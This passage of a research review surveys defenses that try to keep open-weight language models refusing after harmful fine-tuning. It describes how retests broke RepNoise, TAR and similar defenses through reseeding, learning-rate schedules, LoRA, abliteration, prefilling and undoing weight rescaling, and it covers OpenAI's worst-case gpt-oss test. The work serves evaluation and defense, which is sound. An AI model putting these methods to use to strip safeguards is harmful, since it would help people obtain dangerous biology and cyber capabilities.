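A toy calculation with invented numbers shows why the length of an attack matters. Suppose the harmful loss, which an attacker wants to lower, starts at 4. It falls with a slope of 0.05 until the weights are a distance of 1 from the released model, then with a slope of 2. Each training step moves the weights by the learning rate times the slope. With a learning rate of 0.5, a step on the flat stretch covers 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, so the attacker needs 40 steps to cross it. An attack that stops sooner never reaches the steeper slope and leaves the loss above 3.95.

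| Attack steps | Distance from the released model | Harmful loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.000 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 3.999 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 3.975 |
| 40 | 1 | 3.950 |
| 41 | 2 | 1.950 |

The 41st step lowers the loss 40 times as much as the first 40 steps together. A defense that simulates one step measures a drop of about 0.001 and has no information about the steep part. A researcher who stopped the test attack after 40 steps would also conclude that the defense worked. Making the flat stretch twice as long would double the number of steps, but an attacker could cancel that by doubling the learning rate. (Many common optimizers also enlarge their steps where gradients are small, so a real attacker might cross faster than this.)

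Some defenses build flat stretches on purpose. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, introduce BECON, which, like Booster, penalizes the drop in harmful loss after one simulated step. For a small step of length $\rho$ from weights $\theta$ to $\theta'$, that drop is approximately

$$L_h(\theta) - L_h(\theta') \approx \rho \, \|\nabla L_h(\theta)\|$$

so the penalty makes the harmful gradient small at the released weights. BECON also makes the loss curve much more sharply in some directions than in others, which can slow training further. Nguyen and colleagues report that it resists harmful fine-tuning under varied training settings. But the penalty controls the gradient only near the released weights, and it doesn't determine how far the flat region extends.

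Zloczower and colleagues offer the flat stretch as one possible mechanism and don't claim that every defense works this way. The refusal version of TAR, for example, doesn't have to flatten the harmful loss.

### Small changes that overturned RepNoise and TAR

In their designers' tests, RepNoise and TAR resisted attacks that broke earlier defenses. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran those tests on the released models in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, keeping the attacks within or close to the limits the designers had set.

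The smallest change was to shuffle the training data. The original RepNoise code always presented the examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues turned on shuffling, kept the model, data, settings and code the same, and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the RepNoise model about as harmful as an undefended Llama 2 after the same attack. The originally published scores were within the range of the new ones, so the published result was real, but an attacker could avoid it by trying again.

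TAR had the same weakness. Llama 3 8B answers about 70% of the biosecurity questions correctly without TAR, and guessing scores 25%. TAR's designers had reported that two of the attacks failed completely on these questions and that a third brought accuracy back to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each of the three attacks five times, and each attack raised accuracy above 60% at least once.

Other small changes made the attacks more reliable. When Qi and colleagues replaced the designers' training programs with a widely used public one, the RepNoise model became as vulnerable as the undefended one. Changing only how the learning rate varied during the run let the attacker recover most of the knowledge that TAR had blocked every time. TAR seems to have relied partly on an accident of the training process. Under some settings, the first few steps produced enormous gradients that probably damaged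 the model, and a schedule that avoided them removed much of the protection.

#### Knowledge that was still there

RepNoise and TAR both aim to remove harmful information from a model. If they succeeded, training on unrelated data shouldn't bring it back. But Qi and colleagues restored much of the RepNoise model's willingness to answer harmful questions by fine-tuning it on 100 examples that contained no harmful questions or answers. This worked both with obedience examples and with ordinary instructions selected by the method of He and colleagues. Fine-tuning the TAR model on biology text that TAR's designers meant it to retain also restored most of the blocked knowledge.

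The first released version of TAR could answer many biosecurity questions without further training. Its accuracy was close to guessing on the standard test, which compares the probabilities of the four answer letters, but it scored above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in its usual chat format and read its full answers. TAR's designers traced this to biology text that had contaminated the data for preserving ordinary abilities, and they released a version without the problem.

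The corrected version had other drawbacks, which became clearer when Qi and colleagues tested it on a wider range of tasks than the original paper covered.

| Test | Llama 3 8B | With TAR (corrected version) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 32.2% |
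| Answers with the top harm rating (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 18.8% |

The TAR-trained model often produced nonsense, even when asked basic questions such as what microbiology is. It had also become more willing to answer general harmful requests, perhaps because TAR training weakened its original tendency to refuse.

#### How the designers responded

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that the order of the data mattered. They traced part of the problem to a library that had silently replaced their random seeds with a default seed, and they now report averages over three seeds. In five repeats of a 1,000-step attack, the harmful loss stayed flat for about 500 steps every time, then varied widely between runs. This result is the closest real parallel to the toy case. They also reasonably note that holding for 500 steps is impressive for a method that simulates only 64 steps.

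Rosati and colleagues had already disclosed much of RepNoise's fragility in their appendix, where a reader of the main results could easily have missed it. They found that an attack with a higher learning rate raised harmfulness to 0.74, and explained that they left averages over random seeds out of the main paper because the results depended heavily on the seed.

TAR's headline figure for biosecurity is the model's mean accuracy after 28 attacks, but 20 of the 28 were variations of one attack on one dataset. Only two used LoRA, and these largely broke the defense. An attacker would simply use LoRA, so the mean is a poor measure of what an attacker could achieve.

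### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues tested whether defenses that work in a short test still work when the attacker keeps training. They applied six defenses (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to each of four open-weight chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each defended and undefended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs at each of three learning rates, which gave 72 defended runs and 12 undefended runs for comparison. They deliberately kept the attack simple and did not exploit weaknesses of particular defenses.

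At 21 points in each run, they measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, using 1,000 requests that were not in the training data, and capability as average accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions.

Harmfulness was higher at the end than at the start in all 72 defended runs, by an average of 0.372 (range 0.022 to 0.520). This is a fairly weak finding by itself, since even a tiny increase counts. The comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528. The defenses also usually delayed the rise only briefly. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended model.

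The outcomes for capability varied more. The table gives four defended runs at the highest learning rate.

| Defense and model | Harmfulness | Capability, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peak of 0.363, then 0.241 at the end | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

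The Vaccine run is the worst for the defender, because the attack made the model both more harmful and more capable. In the VAA run on Qwen3, accuracy ended close to chance, so the attacker got little of use.

VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception. It stayed at or below 0.069 at all three learning rates. But this model scored only 0.425 for capability before any attack, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr. To get this protection, the developer would have had to give every honest user a much weaker model.

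The experiment used a single random seed for each run, and all the data came from one collection. Training for three epochs repeats the same 9,000 examples, so the results don't show what more varied data would do. The researchers had to adapt SAM-unlearning, which was designed to remove biology knowledge. For four defenses, they used the same capability questions to choose the settings. They didn't test RepNoise or TAR. VAA on Zephyr might also fail under an attack longer than three epochs.

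### Attacks that need no training

A defense against fine-tuning may not matter if the attacker doesn't fine-tune. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested the defenses TAR and SEAM against two older attacks that don't require fine-tuning. Abliteration edits the weights to erase the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described, and prefilling supplies the first few words of a compliant answer for the model to continue.

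The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of harmful requests. "Undefended" means the ordinary chat model.

| Requests | Model | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Undefended | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench | Undefended | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
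| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| HarmBench | Undefended | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

SEAM made the released model refuse more often but gave little protection against abliteration. This makes sense because SEAM ties harmful training to a loss of capability, and abliteration involves no harmful training. Abliteration also hardly affected the SEAM model's capability, as its MMLU score fell only from 63.0% to 61.5%.

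TAR did better, but its MMLU score was 47.4% before any attack, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model. The size of its advantage is also uncertain. Another table in the same paper gives TAR's rate under abliteration as 68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench, and a later experiment with a different judge gives 83% on BeaverTails. Kuo and colleagues also trained TAR themselves, using simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps instead of the original 64. They used the refusal version, which TAR's designers had found much less effective than the version that blocks knowledge.

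The abliteration figures favor the attacker because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as answered if any version worked. This also gave the judge 96 chances to make a mistake. With a single version chosen on separate requests, SEAM's rate on BeaverTails fell from 73% to 58%, and TAR's fell from 26% to 6%. The case against SEAM therefore doesn't depend on the large number of attempts, but the case against TAR on BeaverTails partly does.

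They also tried a remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning, which simulates abliteration during safety training, as TAR simulates fine-tuning. On a small Gemma model, it lowered abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49%, but the model then refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none. When they added it to TAR on Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning attacks still succeeded 43% of the time and abliteration 67%. As with TAR's own patches, the developer has to know about an attack before defending against it.

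*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues more broadly that resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, because people who run a model on their own computers can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with fewer resources than they would need to train it.

### Knowledge removal under attack

A model that has lost dangerous knowledge might withstand attacks that only stop it refusing. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and saved versions at different stages. Together with one released TAR model, this gave them 65 models. They ran 11 attacks on each model. Five changed only the prompt, and six tampered with the model's weights or internal activity.

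The table shows accuracy on questions about dangerous biology for the best version from four of the methods, along with the MT-Bench conversation score.

| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
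| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Tampering recovered nearly everything that representation rerouting had suppressed, although the defense would look almost completely successful if tested only with prompts. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and at most 128 examples, and a single step recovered over 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. TAR mostly resisted the attacks, but its model struggled to write fluent text.

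TAR resisted an attack of 16 steps here. One would expect it to work best against attacks this short, since it simulates attacks of 64 steps in training. The result is consistent with the retest by Qi and colleagues, whose attacks on TAR ran for 1,000 steps.

Che and colleagues also found that fine-tuning attacks can help test closed models. Nobody can try every prompt, so prompt tests may miss a model's worst behavior. In 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. This was still true for 60 of the 65 when the UK AI Security Institute contributed a private prompt attack that the rest of the team hadn't seen. A developer could therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might bring out. All these models came from Llama 3 8B, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

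### Is a delay worth having?

A breakable defense can still reduce casual misuse, because some people will give up if an attack takes extra runs or steps. But the extra effort has been small so far. Qi and colleagues estimate that their changed learning-rate schedule needed about as much computation as the original attacks on TAR, roughly 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations. Repeating an unreliable attack five times takes only five times as much computation.

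*tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that even 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on a small model probably cost about $200. The post notes that an attack's cost depends on the price per step and the number of steps, and that nobody has established how the number of steps grows with model size. If larger models needed many more steps, the same defenses could be much more useful on them.

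The other reply is that an attacker who ends up with a broken model has failed. This is true, but an attacker can save copies during training and keep the best one, so the defense has to break the model before it becomes usefully harmful. The attack also has to be what causes the loss of capability. With TAR, and with VAA on Zephyr, much of the loss was already present when the model was released.

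### Shared benchmarks

Designers have usually tested their defenses with their own attacks, data and measures, which makes the results hard to compare. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) was an early attempt to combine datasets, defenses and measurements in one toolkit, though it didn't cover every method. Hossain and colleagues used its successor, TamperBench, to run nine attacks on 21 models, searching for the most harmful result that kept most of the model's capability. Every model, including five with published defenses, reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 under at least one attack.

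They also built seven defenses themselves on three models. Booster, SDD and two others left average harmfulness after deliberate attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the others. Targeted Vaccine and CTRL cut the Llama models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, from around 0.4 to below 0.1, and average harmfulness still reached 0.70 or more.

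These defenses might have failed because Hossain and colleagues used the default settings from the original papers. To check, they tuned Booster and a version of TAR against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. Under that attack, tuning lowered Booster's score on Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07 and TAR's on Llama 3 8B from 0.39 to 0.22. Under the full-strength attack, every tuned defense still scored at least 0.82. Alignment-stage defenses can therefore help when a customer's data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, even if they don't stop a determined attacker.

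Across the field, defenses do much worse in outside tests than in their designers' own tests. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers often report that defenses resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best defense in outside tests lasted several hundred.

*TamperTest*, another framework, measures behavior throughout the fine-tuning run and combines the results into a single score, the tamper resistance integral. Testing only at the start and end wouldn't show whether a defense failed immediately or held for most of the run. The score is convenient for ranking models, but developers would still need the individual measurements to see when protection fails.

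### What a sound evaluation includes

Qi and colleagues finish with a checklist for testing defenses, and the later retests suggest some additions. Together they amount to the following:

- **State the attacker.** Qi and colleagues compare this to the rating of a safe, which might certify that it withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A defense that protects only against accidents can still be valuable if its designers say so.
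- **Repeat each attack with different random seeds and report the worst result.** The developer can't control which seed an attacker uses.
- **Use established training software.** A faulty or poorly tuned attack makes a defense look stronger than it is.
- **Search widely within the stated limits.** This means different datasets, including harmless ones, and both LoRA and full fine-tuning.
- **Keep training, and measure along the way.** Zloczower and colleagues cite older advice on attacks in machine learning, which is to check that doubling the number of steps doesn't increase success. Few attackers can afford 100 steps but not 1,000.
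- **Run the same attack on an undefended model.** Without this, nobody can tell how much the defense contributed.
- **Measure capability and side effects broadly, before and during the attack.** The questions should differ from those used to tune the defense.
- **Try attacks that need no training.** They are cheap, and an attacker is likely to try them first.
- **Keep the data separate.** Qi and colleagues found that 75.3% of the RepNoise test examples also appeared in the data used for training and attack.
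- **Be slow to say that knowledge is gone.** Researchers should first change the format of the questions and fine-tune the model on unrelated data.

Doing all this takes a lot of compute. Zloczower and colleagues ran 324,000 training steps and produced 2,016 saved versions to test, including some from additional undefended models, and none of their models had more than 13 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues tried only one or two kinds of attack on their two largest models, which have 32 and 70 billion parameters. Both models became about as harmful as their 8-billion-parameter counterparts, or more so. Neither had a published defense, so it is still unknown how these defenses perform at that size.

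## Theory: whether a durable defense is possible

Attackers have beaten nearly every published defense for open-weight models, but this doesn't prove that a better defense is impossible. Theoretical work tries to establish the most a defense could achieve, and which approaches must fail however well developers implement them.

### Four conditions for immunity

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, call a model immune if it meets four conditions:

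- **Resistance:** harmful training fails, or costs more than the attacker can spend.
- **Stability:** the model does about as well as before on harmless tasks, and is no easier to jailbreak.
- **Generalization:** the protection extends to harmful data that the developer didn't have. This can mean new examples of the same kind of harm or, more ambitiously, a different kind.
- **Trainability:** users can still fine-tune the model on harmless data in about the usual number of steps.

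The last condition is optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected. But honest users who want to fine-tune it would then have a reason to break the defense. Published defenses often meet one condition by failing another. TAR, for example, resisted short attacks, but its model lost most of its mathematical ability. RepNoise failed when the harmful data came from a different collection than the data used to train the defense.

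Resistance can be strong or weak. Let $f(\theta_t)$ be the model's harmfulness after $t$ steps of harmful training, and $\phi$ the most harmfulness the developer will accept. Strong resistance means that

$$f(\theta_t) \le \phi \quad \text{for every } t$$

so no amount of training succeeds. Weak resistance requires this only up to some number of steps $T$, which the developer tries to push beyond the attacker's budget.

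Strong resistance is implausible for open weights. A provider that hosts a model can stop a training job, although its screening misses some attacks. Someone who holds the weights can overwrite all of them and, with unlimited data and computing, could train the harmful ability starting from random weights. Rosati and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods that block unauthorized changes to the weights, but a model protected this way would hardly be open in the usual sense.

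The realistic aim is therefore to raise the cost. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, define the cost of adapting a released model $g$ to a level of performance $p$ as

$$C(g \to p) = \min_{A} \, C(A) \quad \text{such that } A(g) \text{ performs at least as well as } p$$

where $A$ is any procedure the attacker could carry out, including the search for training settings that work. This cost has an upper limit. An attacker could pretrain an equivalent model, or train a new one to imitate the released model's outputs, which costs about as much. No defense can withstand someone who can afford either.

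Suppose, with invented figures, that pretraining costs \$10 million and that removing the refusals from an unprotected model costs \$200. The best possible defense would multiply the attacker's cost by 50,000. That limits what developers can hope for, but it doesn't prove that present defenses must be cheap to break. A defense that raised the price to \$1 million would stop most people. (If an equally capable unprotected model were available, the limit would be lower, because the attacker could download that one instead.)

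The definition also explains why developers struggle to show that a defense works, because it uses the minimum resources needed across all attack procedures. One successful attack shows that this minimum is no higher than what the attacker used, but a failed attack shows very little, since an untried method might succeed with fewer resources.

### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue mathematically in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models revert toward their pretraining behavior because pretraining used so much more data than alignment, a tendency they call elasticity. If they are right, attackers should be able to remove refusals with little fine-tuning.

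Their argument treats a model as a program for compressing text. Storing a token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a lower training loss means a smaller file. They consider three independent datasets: a very large one for pretraining ($D_1$), a smaller one for safety training ($D_2$), and a much smaller one for the new fine-tuning ($D_3$). They assume that one model compresses all three together, that larger models can capture longer sequences, and that the probabilities of different responses follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, a Pareto distribution, in every dataset. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how well the model compresses the first two datasets, then

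$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \quad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

where $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger than the safety data, a little new data changes the model's fit to the safety data roughly 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

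The theorem's main weakness is its assumption that the datasets are compressed jointly. Developers train on them one after another, and the earlier data is no longer in use by the time of fine-tuning. The theorem also doesn't give the number of steps or examples an attacker would need. The paper defines $\gamma$ by subtracting the compressed size from a constant, so a rise in $\gamma$ should mean better compression, but the paper interprets a rise as worse compression. The theorem therefore supports the ratio between the two changes better than their direction.

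In the first of two kinds of experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model during ordinary fine-tuning, then trained each version on the others' answers. Training later versions on earlier versions' answers gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so it may have been lower because the earlier versions wrote text that is easier to learn.

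In the second, they trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers were safer before the unsafe training, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. They found a similar pattern when they trained on positive movie reviews and then negative ones, and when they reversed the order.

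These results fit elasticity, but part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. A model that refuses very firmly gets larger gradients from harmful examples, so it should change faster at first whatever its pretraining. The unsafe examples also directly train the model to give unsafe answers, so it is hard to tell whether it is returning to old behavior or learning new behavior. The comparison by amount of pretraining data is the best evidence for the theory, although models with more pretraining are also more capable and may learn faster for that reason. Elasticity plausibly explains why small safety datasets have shallow effects, but it doesn't establish an upper limit on the effort an attack could require.

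### Slowing training through the shape of the loss

Another line of theory tries to make training itself slow. Suppose the loss depends on two weights:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(a x^2 + b y^2\right), \qquad a > b$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ are the curvatures, which measure how sharply the loss bends in each direction. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $x$ by $1 - \eta a$ and $y$ by $1 - \eta b$. If $\eta$ is above $2/a$, $x$ overshoots further each time and training breaks down. With the safe choice $\eta = 1/a$, $x$ reaches its best value at once, but each step multiplies $y$ by only

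$$1 - \frac{b}{a} = 1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}$$

where $\kappa = a/b$ is the condition number. Reducing $y$ to 1% of its starting value takes 44 steps when $\kappa$ is 10 and about 4,600 when $\kappa$ is 1,000, roughly 100 times as many.

*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) proposes raising the condition number for a harmful task while leaving other tasks easy to learn. Its analysis assumes that the pretrained model is linear and that the attacker trains only a linear classifier on top, which is a much simpler case than a language model.

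A high condition number is not enough by itself, because an attacker who only needs to change $x$ in the example above can do so in one step at any $\kappa$. BECON therefore also flattens the harmful loss near the released weights. Nguyen and colleagues tested the two parts on Llama 2 7B, using mathematics data that was 20% harmful. Raising the condition number alone reduced harmful answers from 23.9% to 20.1%, flattening alone reduced them to 10.4%, and both together to 3.7%.

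They then trained protected models on harmful data alone. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after different numbers of passes over the data.

| Defense | 5 passes | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6 | 50.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 54.9 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 55.8 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 3.4 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 52.5 |

BECON protected best against short attacks, but all three models ended up about equally harmful. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that it slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it. Their mathematics predicts this, because the guaranteed gap between the attacker and the goal shrinks as the attacker takes more steps or uses a higher learning rate.

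#### Rescaling the weights

*Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation* (Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to slow training on every kind of data. For example, if a model multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, the pairs (1, 1) and (0.001, 1,000) give the same output. But with a squared-error loss, the curvature with respect to $w_1$ is proportional to $w_2^2$, so it is a million times higher for the second pair. The attacker then has to use a learning rate about a million times smaller. If the curvature is raised far enough, the updates become too small to change the weights, which the computer stores as rounded numbers.

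*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents the full version of the method, SpecDef. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices, which measure how strongly each matrix stretches its input, and inserts extra layers that cancel the effect on the output. The rescaling takes under 15 seconds for a 20-billion-parameter model. Llama 3.1 8B's scores on general tests changed by about one point or less.

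With a multiplier of 10,000, at all five learning rates, every attempt to retrain dangerous biology knowledge into Llama 3.1 8B broke down. Training on harmful answers broke down in every run only when the multiplier reached 1 million. Smaller multipliers sometimes sped up the attack, because they enlarged the gradients without making training unstable. SpecDef fails the trainability condition because it also blocks harmless fine-tuning.

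An attacker could respond by changing the optimizer, which in theory helps a great deal. Newton's method, which uses curvature as well as gradients, solves the two-weight example in one step at any condition number. But computing exact curvature is infeasible for a large model. Rosati and colleagues tried three practical optimizers that partly adjust for the shape of the loss, and none defeated SpecDef when the multiplier was high enough.

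Undoing the rescaling works much better. In the small example, an attacker can replace (0.001, 1,000) with (1, 1). Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and prove that, more generally, an attacker can reduce the largest singular value from $M$ to $M^{1/k}$ by spreading each oversized matrix over $k$ layers. With three layers, a value of 1 million becomes 100. The attacker's model grows only in proportion to $k$, even if the defender raises the multiplier enormously.

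Rosati and colleagues tested this on a model with 360 million parameters. After they rescaled every layer, reversing the slowdown required making the model 4 times larger for a multiplier of 100,000 and 10 times larger for 10 million. Even with the larger multiplier, a training step took less than three times as long. They also prove, under standard assumptions, that only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit, so the result applies to all defenses that work this way. They still think such defenses could prevent accidents, where nobody is trying to undo them.

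#### Making training use more memory

Sakamoto and colleagues reject both approaches. Informed attackers can reverse simple rescaling, and a developer who searches for weights that resist gradient descent has to use gradient descent to find them. In a small image classifier, none of their searches found resistant weights without changing the model's behavior, even though rescaling proves that such weights exist.

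They instead replace blocks of the model with deep stacks of narrow layers that compute nearly the same function. Someone running the model can discard each layer's result after using it, but ordinary training has to keep all the results in memory. They derive that the memory needed for ordinary training grows with $d/r$, the model's width divided by the width of the narrow layers. The derivation doesn't cover an attacker who saves memory by recomputing the results when needed. They report that none of their own adaptive attacks, including LoRA and converting the blocks back, made fine-tuning easy again. Outsiders may do better, as they did against earlier defenses, and anyone who defeated the defense could share the resulting model. The defense would also make fine-tuning harder for honest users.

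### Knowledge the model never had

All of these methods leave the harmful knowledge in the weights. If a model had never learned it, an attacker would have to obtain the information and teach it to the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents related to biological threats. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much training as earlier defenses had survived.

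That attack used less than a thousandth as many tokens as pretraining, and O'Brien and colleagues ask whether such resistance is enough. They expect attackers to find good data harder to get than computing power. They note that the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity datasets and tests they drew on cost over \$200,000 to make.

Rosati and colleagues later reported a less favorable result. At their highest learning rate, about 126 steps raised a filtered model's accuracy on the biology questions from 41% to 62%, although 510 steps at a lower rate raised it only to 48%. The two studies used different tests. O'Brien and colleagues had removed questions that models could guess, after finding that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original set. Some of the rapid gain may therefore come from learning how to answer the test.

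Filtering also has limits that more training data can't fix. The filtered models could use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, and no defense in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with such a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply. Complying with a request takes no special knowledge, so a developer can't make compliance hard to learn by leaving documents out.

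### The two positions on durability

Researchers hopeful about durable defenses argue that making attacks harder is valuable even if a defense can't guarantee to stop them. Tamirisa and colleagues presented TAR as a safeguard that survives hundreds of fine-tuning steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that no current method for open-weight models gives hard guarantees, but several can meaningfully reduce risk, especially in combination.

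Skeptics doubt that defenses hinder attackers enough, or reliably enough, to influence a decision to release a model. Qi and colleagues warn against relying too much on current safeguards. Zloczower and colleagues saw harmfulness rise in all 72 of their defended runs. They argue that every defense they reviewed assumes limits on the attacker that nothing enforces after release.

Neither side claims that strong resistance is possible, so they disagree mainly about how difficult a defense can make an attack while keeping the model useful. The skeptics have the better evidence on refusals, while the optimists' best evidence comes from models that lack the harmful knowledge.

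Skeptics should change their minds if independent attackers, free to choose their own data and methods, failed to break a fully capable model after using a substantial fraction of the compute needed to pretrain it. A proof of the minimum compute required by any attack would be more convincing, but SpecDef's guarantees hold only against attackers who don't adapt to it. Those who think a durable defense is possible should change their minds if someone extended the result on rescaling to defenses that remove information, or found that attacks on protected models still take little compute as the models grow. For filtered models, the strongest evidence against durability would be a small, inexpensive dataset that taught one to do dangerous work in practice, not just to score higher on multiple-choice questions.

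## Developers' risk tests and the decision to offer fine-tuning

No defense reliably keeps an open-weight model refusing harmful requests, so a cautious developer should assume that someone will remove the refusals. The release decision then depends on how much harm the model could help with without them. OpenAI tested this in 2025, before releasing gpt-oss-120b, by removing the model's refusals and then trying to make it as dangerous as possible.

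### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and at least $1 million for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Most attacks in the research literature cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

A round of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance was enough to bring the model's refusals of unsafe requests close to 0%, and the model could keep its scores on tests such as GPQA. The researchers then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity, two of the three areas tracked by the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. They left out the third, AI self-improvement, because they judged the model to be far from dangerous there. The framework rates a model "High"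 in biology if it would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web and gave it specialist data. The table compares the resulting model with human experts, OpenAI's closed model o3, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Subject | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
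| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3, level with the open models |
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that papers seldom contain | 80% | One point above o3, level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Not given | Below the experts and o3, clearly above the open models |

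The version OpenAI released scored 0 on the first test because it refused to answer. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web access. On four further tests, which OpenAI ran with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

Cybersecurity training achieved much less. The researchers used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that require breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where a model must link many steps into a complete attack, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Removing refusals could not help, because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. It failed mostly for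 general reasons, such as managing its time badly and misusing its tools.

Wallace and colleagues also estimated that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take about 367 attempts at each. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a private copy of some software for flaws, but probably couldn't on a live system without being noticed.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that another open model already scored about as well on most tests. Both findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

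### What a developer can learn from testing its own model

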